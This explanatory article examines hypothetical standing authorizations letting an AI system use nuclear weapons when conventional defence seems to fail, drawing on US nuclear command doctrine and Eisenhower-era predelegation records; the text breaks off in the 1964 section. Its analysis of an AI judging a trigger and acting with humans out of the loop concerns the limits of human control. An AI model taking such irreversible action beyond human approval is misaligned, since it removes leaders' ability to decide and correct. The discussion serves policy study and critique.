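# Advance authorization for an AI system to use nuclear weapons when conventional forces seem to be failing

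## What such a clause is and how nuclear authority normally works

An advance authorization for an AI system to use nuclear weapons would be a written permission, signed in peacetime or early in a war, that lets a military computer system use those weapons once a stated condition holds, without anyone making a new decision. This kind of permission is a standing authorization clause. Leaders have also given human officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances, a practice called predelegation. President Dwight Eisenhower did this for American commanders in the late 1950s.

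No government has publicly given a machine the same permission, so the only evidence of how it would work comes from related cases, such as the old orders to human commanders, experiments on how people delegate, crises simulated with language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the record of automated military systems. The version that raises the most questions takes effect when conventional (non-nuclear) forces seem to be failing.

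### The parts of a clause

Here is an invented example, which comes from no real order:

> If conventional means are judged insufficient to prevent defeat, the system may employ all available means.

It sounds like ordinary military prose, and nearly everything that matters is missing from it.

The phrase "are judged" doesn't specify who does the judging. It could be a general staff, a cabinet, or the AI system itself. If a cabinet judges, the system does little more than carry out a decision that people have just made. If the system judges, it both determines that the condition has been met and acts on that finding, with no person intervening between the two steps.

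The condition is loosely defined. "Defeat" could mean losing a battle, a province, an army or the state. "Insufficient" needs a time horizon, because forces that cannot stop a breakthrough this week may be able to next month with reinforcements. It also needs a probability threshold. Defeat is still uncertain when a model puts its chance at 60 percent, so someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the authorization takes effect. If the drafters don't set that threshold, the engineers will, or it will result from the model's training without anyone having chosen it.

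The clause authorizes "all available means" without using the word "nuclear". That phrase covers whatever weapons the system can reach, including any connected to it later. A leader could sign the clause with drones and cruise missiles in mind, but if technicians connected the system to a nuclear force a year later, the clause would arguably cover that force too. A careful drafter would either exclude nuclear weapons by name or state which ones the system may use, how many, and against what.

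The sentence also leaves out who grants the authority and how long it lasts. An order with no end date can stay in force after the war plan behind it has been dropped and the leader who signed it is gone. Predelegation to an AI system adds a problem that predelegation to people never had, because developers replace AI models within months. A permission addressed to "the system" passes to a replacement the signer never assessed, unless the text makes the permission lapse.

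Confirmation and revocation are missing as well. A clause could require an officer to confirm each use, but then the officer makes a new decision and little remains of the advance authorization. For revocation to work, someone must hold the power to cancel, and the cancellation must reach the system before it acts, possibly over damaged or jammed links. The system must also distinguish a genuine cancellation from an enemy's forgery, and a stricter check is harder for the rightful leader to pass during an attack.

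Even the word "may" is hard to apply to a machine. An officer who may use a weapon can also decline, for reasons the drafter never imagined. For a machine, the difference between "may" and "must" has to come from either a rule that an engineer wrote or a disposition that the model picked up in training.

### Who decides and who carries out the order

Nuclear-armed states normally reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons to a head of state or government, sometimes with a small council. In the United States, whose arrangement is the best documented, the president alone can order nuclear use, a power known as sole authority. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a 1948 National Security Council paper first codified this power, and a 2024 Defense Department report is the latest to reaffirm it officially. The power rests largely on policy tradition, and its usual legal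 support is the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Military advisers may counsel the president, but they must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, answered "Yes" when asked whether the president should be the sole authority for authorizing and terminating nuclear use.

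The president did not control the use of nuclear weapons at first. General Leslie Groves, the director of the bomb project, drafted the July 1945 directive for the atomic bombing of Japan, and the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved it. As Knight-Boyle recounts, it ordered the first bomb dropped on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs on the same list of cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff," so the later bombs needed no new decision. In form, then, the only nuclear attacks in history took place under a standing authorization to human commanders. President Harry Truman took control of nuclear use in August 1945, and Knight-Boyle thinks his exclusion from much of the planning was probably a major reason.

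A president's orders reach nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects them to cost $154 billion to sustain and modernize from 2025 through 2034. Broadly, according to the Congressional Research Service, the people and equipment in NC3 collect information on threats, bring it to the president, advise on responses, carry the president's choice to the forces and control the targeting. Those forces are bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

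American doctrine separates this equipment from nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the exercise of the president's authority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists NC2's five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after the decision. He adds that the decision is supposed to come at the end of a long process with many interdependent systems. Under this division, a clause that lets the AI system judge how the war is going would have it decide and direct the forces based on its own monitoring.

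NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem, and Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that it is central to nuclear command and has no simple solutions. Extra locks and approvals help prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but they can also block a legitimate order if an attack kills the people needed to unlock the weapons or approve their use. In the standard vocabulary set out by the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), positive control ensures that the weapons can be used on command, and negative control prevents any other use. An assertive system keeps the power to use them at the centre, while a delegative one gives it to commanders. A state can move between these categories, and some may loosen their controls as a crisis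 deepens.

Predelegation serves the "always" demand by covering cases in which the legitimate order cannot come because the person who would give it is dead or cut off. While an army is losing, however, the president is normally alive, informed and able to give an order that the existing apparatus would carry out. A clause about failing conventional forces therefore replaces the president's judgment about whether to give the order, without closing any gap in "always."

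### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation classify systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person intervenes in time. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

In nuclear command, "human in the loop" has in practice meant that people verify and analyze the information coming from the command systems, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). Officials now use the phrase with varying strictness. Trevithick's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes a US Air Force panel in March 2025 at which Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara promised that a human, the president, would always decide on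 nuclear use. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, on the same panel, also insisted on a human in the loop but described that person's job mainly as checking that the data are right. Trevithick summarizes the officers' position as humans "in or at least on the loop." The phrase can therefore refer to someone who decides whether to use a nuclear weapon or to someone who checks data, which are very different jobs.

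Under the hypothetical standing clause, the human is out of the loop. Having a human in the loop requires a person to approve the particular action, and the signer approved a whole class of future actions without seeing the circumstances of any of them. A defender of the clause could still argue that a human made the decision on the day of signing and that the machine only carries it out, but this does not meet the requirement. If an officer could veto the system's actions, a human would be on the loop, but only while the officer was awake, reachable and able to respond in time.

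### A missing leader and a losing war

Advance authorization to use nuclear weapons can depend on two kinds of condition. A loss-of-contact trigger is met when nobody can reach the leader, usually after an attack. British prime ministers write sealed letters for the commanders of the country's missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Perimeter system used partial automation to prepare for the same situation. An insufficiency trigger is met when a person or system judges that conventional forces cannot prevent defeat.

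Whether officers have lost contact with the leader is a question of fact, which they can check through several independent channels. They can still mistake a broken link for a destroyed capital, so a sensible drafter would also require evidence of an actual attack. But whether the leader can be reached is already settled when they check, and a mistake can come to light when contact is restored.

Deciding that conventional forces are insufficient requires forecasting how the war will end. Whoever makes the forecast has to estimate the enemy's reserves and will to go on, the arrival of allies, the chance of a ceasefire, and what their own commanders might still try. They also have to conclude that no remaining conventional option would prevent defeat, which no sensor can measure. Once nuclear weapons are used, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right, because the war is no longer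 being fought with conventional forces alone.

American practice calls for missile warnings to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. If a radar fault produces a phantom missile, the satellite should detect no hot exhaust. A forecast of defeat has no equivalent cross-check. A second model could repeat the calculation, but if it uses the same intelligence reports, it will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

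The drafter of an insufficiency trigger also has to explain why the system should not simply ask the leader, who can still be reached. One possible reason is that the fighting may move faster than any consultation. Another is commitment, since an enemy who believes that the response is automatic has less reason to hope that a frightened president will hold back. Both are real arguments in deterrence theory, but neither improves the forecast of conventional failure on which the trigger depends.

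### First use against a conventional attack

Several nuclear powers have based their policy on something close to the insufficiency condition. They plan, or have planned, for first use in response to a conventional attack, which means using nuclear weapons before the opponent has used any.

Russia's published doctrine contains the clearest current text. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression that endangered the existence of the state. The revision that President Vladimir Putin signed in November 2024 lowered the threshold to conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. The older wording was closer to "defeat." The newer wording does not require that conventional defence has failed or is about to fail, and a serious loss of territory might satisfy it. In both versions, the president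 makes the decision.

Pakistan has published no comparable document, and it has refused to rule out first use against India's larger conventional forces. The most specific statement came from Lt. Gen. Khalid Kidwai, then head of the organization that manages the arsenal, in a conversation that two Italian researchers published in 2002. His conditions for nuclear use included the conquest of a large part of Pakistan's territory, the destruction of a large part of its land or air forces, economic strangulation, and internal destabilization. The first two come close to an insufficiency trigger, though "a large part" is undefined. Pakistan later developed the short-range Nasr missile, which its officials describe as a response to a limited Indian armoured attack.

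NATO faced the same problem in Cold War Europe, where its planners expected Warsaw Pact armies to outnumber their own. Under the strategy of flexible response, which the alliance adopted in 1967, it would first meet a conventional attack with conventional defence. If that failed, it could escalate deliberately, including with limited nuclear strikes. In the 1980s the alliance's supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers, publicly warned that a major conventional attack would force him to request nuclear release within days. In making that request, the commander would be judging that the conventional defence was failing, but political leaders would decide how to respond.

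American policy still keeps the possibility open without defining it. In the same answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll rejected a promise of no first use because it would remove a "necessary degree of ambiguity" that helps deter, among other things, large-scale conventional attack.

These doctrines show that states do write insufficiency conditions into nuclear policy, but they give much less support to letting a machine judge whether such a condition is met. A vague threshold can work well as a threat because the enemy cannot tell how far it is safe to go, and a leader can decide what it means later, based on the facts of the crisis. A standing clause removes the leader's later decision, so its drafters must either define terms like "critical threat" and "a large part" years in advance or let the software define them during the war.

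### AI in nuclear command today

Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. Yet participants in a workshop seven months earlier broadly agreed that it was already there, mainly in early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions of "AI." The workshop report includes older rule-based programs, such as those that merge warning data from several command centres. According to the report, it is unclear whether the United States is even considering generative models, the technology behind chatbots, for NC3.

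More recent evidence suggests that adoption is slow. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (June 2026) judged that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work, though some AI was going into NC3 cybersecurity. Old equipment is one obstacle. Participants at the Federation's workshop said that much of the American system is not modern enough to run AI in operations immediately, and that the government had no agreed guidance for judging proposals to add it. In remarks reported by Salem in *STRATCOM*, Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, has since listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks the Pentagon is pursuing as it rebuilds its nuclear forces.

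There is no public evidence that any state has given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes a senior US defense official who told the Washington Post in February 2026 that there was "no policy under consideration" to do so. Secret arrangements could still exist, since governments have hidden nuclear orders before.

Officials and outside supporters ask for more modest uses of AI. In Trevithick's account, Neuman wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, and Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, hoped to give a president military options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies planning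 and predictive maintenance as promising uses, provided that human judgment remains part of critical decisions. The Federation's participants were comfortable with using AI for maintenance but put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses, and some feared that faster analysis would push leaders to decide faster.

Early warning divides opinion more sharply. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes software that would assess whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, compare its heat signature with those of known launches, and spot faulty sensors. All of these could catch a false alarm before it reached a president. The Arms Control Association considers reliance on such pattern analysis premature. Few real data on nuclear operations exist, so developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and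 it might learn warning signs that exist only in the simulations.

The proposal closest to an insufficiency trigger is in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), which calls for the Pentagon to build models that forecast how an adversary's leaders would react to American moves. In Peters's example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might then estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters would give commanders these figures as one input among others, and says that humans should never cede the choice of action or targets. A system working under the invented clause would need a similar forecast of whether the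 war was lost, and the system itself would act on it.

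## How Eisenhower's advance authorization was drafted and reviewed

The real document closest to the invented clause is a set of instructions in which Eisenhower told a few senior commanders when they could use nuclear weapons without asking him. He first approved the instructions in January 1959, after officials had worked on them for nearly three years, and the officials kept revising them until May 1960. Many of the drafts and meeting notes are now public, including records of arguments over single words.

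### From one sentence to an authorization

Some officials resisted the idea early. In a late 1953 paper, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they wanted the president to decide on atomic weapons "from case to case in the light of the actual circumstances." They worried that using the weapons in a limited war might widen the fighting or lose the United States the support of its allies. But they accepted that some cases would be "virtually automatic," such as retaliation for an atomic Pearl Harbor.

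Eisenhower wanted more freedom than this in Europe. In December 1954, according to a White House memorandum (1954), he indicated that if American forces were to stay there, "we must and will retain the freedom" to initiate the use of atomic weapons when those forces came under threat.

In March 1956 Eisenhower approved a new basic national security policy, under which the armed forces would use nuclear weapons "as authorized by the President." After taking note of a memorandum on presidential authorization from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, he approved the paragraph with an extra sentence, which the documentary website The President and the Bomb reproduces: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." This established as government policy that a president could authorize nuclear use in advance, though the sentence did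 not itself give anyone that authorization.

Eisenhower gave his first advance authorization in April 1956, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. The authorization covered defence against air attack on the United States and its coastal approaches.

A draft from February 1957 went much further. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, describes its conditions as so broad that a hostile attack nearly anywhere would have met them. ("Expenditure" was the official word for use.) A commander who held the authority could act when he could not get a decision from the president, and when, in his own judgment, time and circumstances did not permit one. But commanders were not to use nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to protect minor forces. They had to limit the size and number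 of weapons, and the choice of military targets, to what was necessary, which they would judge themselves. They also had to report any use to the president immediately.

In mid-May, State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* to accept part of the plan. That part would let the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack had cut him off from the president.

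Eisenhower approved the authorization a week later, on 22 May 1957. By Lay's account, it covered air and sea attacks on the United States, attacks by the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" on American forces abroad or in international waters, and nuclear attack on the continental United States. Nobody below the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces could hold the authority. None of the new authority took effect until the Defense Department had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved them, which took another twenty months.

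### What commanders could do without asking

A censored text of the instructions became public only in 2001, after the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, had sought its release since 1993. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the Soviet or Chinese attacks that could justify nuclear use: missiles fired at the United States from a submarine, an attack by missiles or aircraft on a "major U.S. force," a "major assault" in a foreign area occupied by major American forces, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The officers with this authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. The National Security Archive (2001) adds that the Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation after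 a nuclear attack on the country if he could not reach the president or a successor.

The authorization depended heavily on the meaning of "major." A 1958 draft that Lay read defined "attack" as a hostile assault large enough to put the country's security, or one of its major forces, in "immediate and vital" danger. According to the Archive, the approved instructions also required that forces attacking Americans overseas show "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective." A commander therefore had to judge the enemy's intent as well as the size of the attack.

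The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), by President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized the orders as covering four emergencies. Johnson had approved an updated version of the orders by then, but the National Security Archive considers it essentially the same as Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
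|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
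| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy connected the looser rule for the two defensive cases with Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces.

The authority was also temporary. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs instructed the head of the Strategic Air Command to treat it as effective "only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or whoever had taken his place. Under the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander therefore had to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that they might receive a recall order before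 they reached the target area. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, so for them the time limit helps only before launch.

### The commander facing a rout in Europe

Burr finds nothing in the instructions for American forces overseas, apart from the word "missiles," that specifically distinguishes nuclear from conventional attack. If Warsaw Pact armies had suddenly invaded West Germany and overwhelmed the American troops there with conventional weapons, the head of the European Command would have had the authority to use nuclear weapons.

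The instructions deliberately covered non-nuclear attacks. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that on 19 December 1958 Eisenhower asked whether they applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His national security assistant, Gordon Gray, replied that they applied to "any attack, nuclear or non-nuclear," that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, though the situation had to be clear. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, added that commanders could pursue the attackers into any territory except the Soviet Union, and could enter Soviet territory too if the United States itself had been attacked. Burr points out that American and NATO war plans of the time also called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major European war. Eisenhower had reservations about answering a conventional attack this way, but he found the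 risk tolerable because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make decisions that would destroy their own country.

The overseas provision combines a loss-of-contact trigger with something close to an insufficiency trigger. The commander had to try to reach the president only as far as the survival of his command allowed, so a general whose army was collapsing could decide that he would lose it if he waited for an answer. In the Archive's reading, he could act either because he could not reach the president or because he needed "to avert a catastrophic defeat." To act on the second ground, he had to forecast what would happen if the conventional defence continued on its own. This forecast is narrower than the one in the invented clause, because he had to judge only the fate of his own force, not how the whole war would end.

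During the review, Eisenhower himself questioned whether conventional weapons would be insufficient. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* describes a meeting on 10 September 1958 at which one paragraph troubled him. He asked why commanders could not simply shoot the plane down or destroy the submarine without nuclear weapons. On reflection, he decided that nuclear anti-aircraft warheads and nuclear depth charges might be appropriate. He was considering a single plane or submarine, in peacetime, with an adviser present, which is much easier than judging whether conventional forces can still save a retreating army.

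The order to the general in Europe remains partly secret. In the published copy, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, censors removed the subject line and four whole pages. The released text authorizes him to use nuclear weapons to defend American forces against "Sino-Soviet Bloc attacking forces" in circumstances of "grave necessity." The missing pages could contain a stricter rule for conventional attacks, but Gray's answer to the president makes that unlikely. So does *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020), which shows that in 1968 Johnson's advisers were still recommending that he take the nuclear response to a conventional attack out of the plan. The general instructions also have gaps. The Defense Department's representative on the declassification panel apparently objected to releasing them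 in full because some passages related to war plans still in effect in 2001.

### The president as editor

The National Security Archive has catalogued the surviving drafting papers, which come from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the staff of the National Security Council. State and Defense brought Eisenhower a draft on 27 June 1958. He objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," but conceded that the need for a rapid response could require "greater delegation."

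Dulles worried more about politics. He expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the instructions to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The officials also agreed that a commander defending forces abroad would have to respect any agreement with the host country. Lay noticed that this new wording weakened an original provision, which had required the host country's consent outright.

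Lay raised several problems with the amended draft. He asked whether the phrase "within effective enemy striking range" still meant anything now that missiles could travel so far. He questioned a rule that let commanders assume an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, because the attacking submarine or aircraft might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also permitted commanders to hit every element of the attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay saw that if the enemy was using long-range weapons, this defensive rule could permit retaliation against the enemy's homeland.

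Gray took Lay's analysis to the September meeting, where he and Eisenhower spent about an hour and a half on the draft. The draft gave a submarine trying to enter an American harbour underwater as one example of an attack. Eisenhower emphatically rejected the example, saying the country had other ways of dealing with a submarine. He compared the case to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea, presumably meaning that an intrusion is not an attack. He also wanted the word "clearly" added wherever the general authorization appeared, so that commanders could act only when the urgency of the situation "clearly" did not permit a decision by the president. This raised the standard, but commanders would still decide whether a situation met it.

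Eisenhower was most insistent about guarding against false information. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for news, and he refused to accept the section on retaliation until it specified how a commander would authenticate an attack. He wanted the commander to know that a nuclear attack had in fact occurred on the continental United States. The later orders to the Strategic Air Command do refer to an attack "authenticated through prescribed procedures" that the president had approved. The orders to the Atlantic commander are more worrying because the surviving wording could let him treat a loss of communications as proof of an attack. The commander had to try every available means of communication, but once he had established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States."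 Censors cut much of the surrounding text, so he may have needed other evidence as well.

At the December meeting, Eisenhower tested the revised text against particular cases. He asked whether, if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the USS Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to inflate into a major attack on the fleet. He pointed out that there was "an infinite variety of conditions possible." Quarles replied that the letter set out only principles and that each commander would receive separate instructions for such contingencies. Eisenhower kept the letter for further study. The Archive adds that he did not want commanders to pass the authority down, for example to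 the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. The same principle would have barred a commander from passing it to a computer without that approval.

After Eisenhower approved the instructions, wording was still a problem in other documents. In July 1959, while he was revising the basic policy paper, officials disputed whether it should refer to "designated commanders," "organized units" or "combatant forces." The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President* records that he was displeased at not finding language that was "clear and decisive" and would convey his intention to everyone concerned.

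In November, Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, and again warned against language that could be read as "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance on obtaining the government's consent. He also wanted Gates to meet the authorized commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

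### A trusted commander and a machine

In "Ike's Hair Trigger," a 1998 article that Burr calls the basic study of these decisions, the political scientist Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control on such a critical area" and accepted the added danger. Part of the answer must be that Eisenhower, by Burr's account, had great confidence that the top commanders receiving this control would not overstep their instructions. He insisted on approving them personally, had Gates talk the text through with them, and seems to have counted on their reluctance to start a nuclear war.

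An AI system could match some of this and do better in a few respects. Engineers could test it on thousands of invented crises, including the torpedoed carrier and the submarine in the harbour, which nobody could do with the head of the European Command. The procedural duties also suit a machine, whereas an officer under bombardment might manage none of them. The system could report every action immediately and keep trying every link to the president, and its designers could make its authority lapse as soon as one link worked.

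Tests cannot easily supply the "one mind" that Eisenhower asked for. He knew that no list of examples would cover the infinite variety of conditions, and a system that gave his answer on every test might still depart from it in a case nobody had thought of. A general might too, but the generals had spent their careers in the same institutions as Eisenhower, so he had a reason apart from any test to expect them to read a new situation roughly as he would. A model trained on large amounts of human writing might well recognize the Panay incident for what it was, but test results would be nearly all the evidence about whether it would act on that understanding in a real war.

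A defender of the clause could fairly reply that Eisenhower's trust was less personal than it looks, because the orders went to the holders of particular posts, and those posts changed hands. But each new commander came from the same small pool of senior officers, and a president could repeat the conversation that Gates was supposed to have. With an AI system, officials would have to repeat the whole review whenever developers replaced or retrained the model. Eisenhower's officials took twenty months to produce instructions that he would approve and then revised them for sixteen more, and at that pace developers would replace the model before its review was finished.

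The generals' reluctance is hard to assess because the attack that would have tested it never came. Gray had doubts about how much restraint to expect in battle. In July 1959, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting Between President Eisenhower and His Special Assistant*, he told Eisenhower that it seemed impossible to him for a commander, once engaged, to do anything but try to defeat local aggression. A commander who was losing that fight, and who had nuclear weapons and permission to use them, would have been strongly tempted to do so. He would also have known that he might have to answer for the decision, and that Soviet retaliation could kill him and the people he was defending.

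An AI system has no comparable stake in the outcome. Its designers could make it cautious in another way, such as by setting a very high threshold for acting, and the system would apply that threshold when a frightened or exhausted officer might not. This is an advantage if the threshold is right, but the designers would have to choose it in peacetime, without knowing how often the system's forecasts would be wrong in a war. An officer can also become more reluctant to act as the situation looks stranger, whereas an AI system would do so only if its training had produced that response and the response held up under conditions unlike those in training.

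An AI system's authorization would also be harder to keep secret. Eisenhower could limit his instructions to six or seven readers because a commander needs only to read an order and understand it. The people who train, test and maintain an AI system have to know what it may do, or they cannot test the cases that matter most. Testing the system well would therefore mean telling many more people about the clause, which would make the leaks that Dulles feared much more likely.

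## How later leaders lost sight of standing nuclear orders

Eisenhower left office in January 1961, eight months after the last revision of his instructions, but they stayed in effect for years. No released document gives an end date for them. Some of the few officials who knew about the instructions thought they were dangerous, but no president changed them substantially until October 1968.

### What Kennedy inherited

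On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower showed him how a president would direct the government in an emergency. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), helicopters arrived exactly five minutes after Eisenhower phoned for them in a trial run, and an aide showed Kennedy the satchel and the book of emergency documents.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's new national security adviser, wrote him a two-page memorandum that the National Security Archive lists under 30 January 1961. The Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes his warning about "decisions-in-advance," under which a subordinate commander who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach Kennedy might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative."

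Bundy's phrase covers conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. A large Soviet tank offensive would be a substantial military action, so he was describing roughly the situation of the general in Europe whose army is collapsing. The instructions let that general strike the Soviet Union itself only if the United States was also under attack. Bundy may not have known about this limit so early in the job, or he may have expected a nuclear exchange in Europe to spread.

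Kennedy let the instructions stand, though according to the National Security Archive he reaffirmed them only tacitly. They were in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He may have had a good reason to keep them, because without them a strike on Washington might have left nobody with the authority to retaliate. But that reason applies to a nuclear attack on the United States, and it is much weaker as a reason to keep the permission that worried Bundy.

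### Two capitals repeat their orders

During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy worried that officers might fire without him. He wanted the Joint Chiefs to repeat the order that nobody was to launch the American Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy without his authorization. As the History News Network recounts, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze protested that the crews were surely "thoroughly indoctrinated not to fire." Kennedy answered, "Well, let's do it again, Paul." Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had sent the message to the NATO commander. The message dealt with the Jupiters and did not change the general instructions to senior commanders.

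The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a similar problem in Cuba. His forces there, under General Issa Pliyev, had tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, as well as the longer-range missiles that caused the crisis. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. As far as the Archive's editors can tell, the officers in Cuba could not fire the longer-range missiles without codes from Moscow but could physically use the tactical weapons.

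It is much less clear whether the local commanders had permission. A draft order dated 8 September 1962 would have let them use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if they could not contact Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, probably because Khrushchev had not approved it. In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same authority orally before they left for Cuba. Other Soviet veterans agreed, but some historians maintain that Pliyev never had this authority.

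If the authority existed, Moscow withdrew it in two steps. On 22 October, when Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion but excluded the missile division and all nuclear warheads from the order. On 27 October, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. He applied the ban to tactical weapons as well as missiles and asked Pliyev to confirm receipt.

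The National Security Archive treats this ban as indirect support for Gribkov, because Soviet leaders would hardly have worried so much about unauthorized use if the commanders had expected to wait for orders. This support is fairly weak, since leaders may repeat a ban as a precaution. Kennedy had just insisted on repeating an order to crews who, as far as Nitze knew, already understood that they could not fire. Malinovsky's use of "confirm" also suggests that he was restating an earlier prohibition, perhaps the one from 22 October.

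The telegram left the weapons where they were. On the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, Soviet troops unloaded more tactical warheads from a ship, because Moscow still planned to leave them on the island. Around 5 November, Malinovsky told Pliyev that nobody had discussed withdrawing them and that they should stay "under your command." Until the last warheads left Cuba on 1 December, the ban depended on the obedience of officers who were able to break it.

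American intelligence did not detect any nuclear warheads in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Reconnaissance aircraft had photographed a Luna launcher by 25 October, but planners discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. Analysts also mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, was shocked to learn about the tactical nuclear weapons from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana thirty years later. If Soviet commanders in Cuba did have permission to use these weapons, an American invasion could have set off a nuclear response, but the permission did nothing to deter an invasion because Washington had never considered that it might exist.

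### The renewal of 1964

By January 1963 McNamara had decided that American predelegation was "not in the US interest," according to the National Security Archive. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he wanted only the president to decide how to respond. The Cuban crisis may have influenced him, since the Air Force had blundered by test-firing a long-range missile during it.

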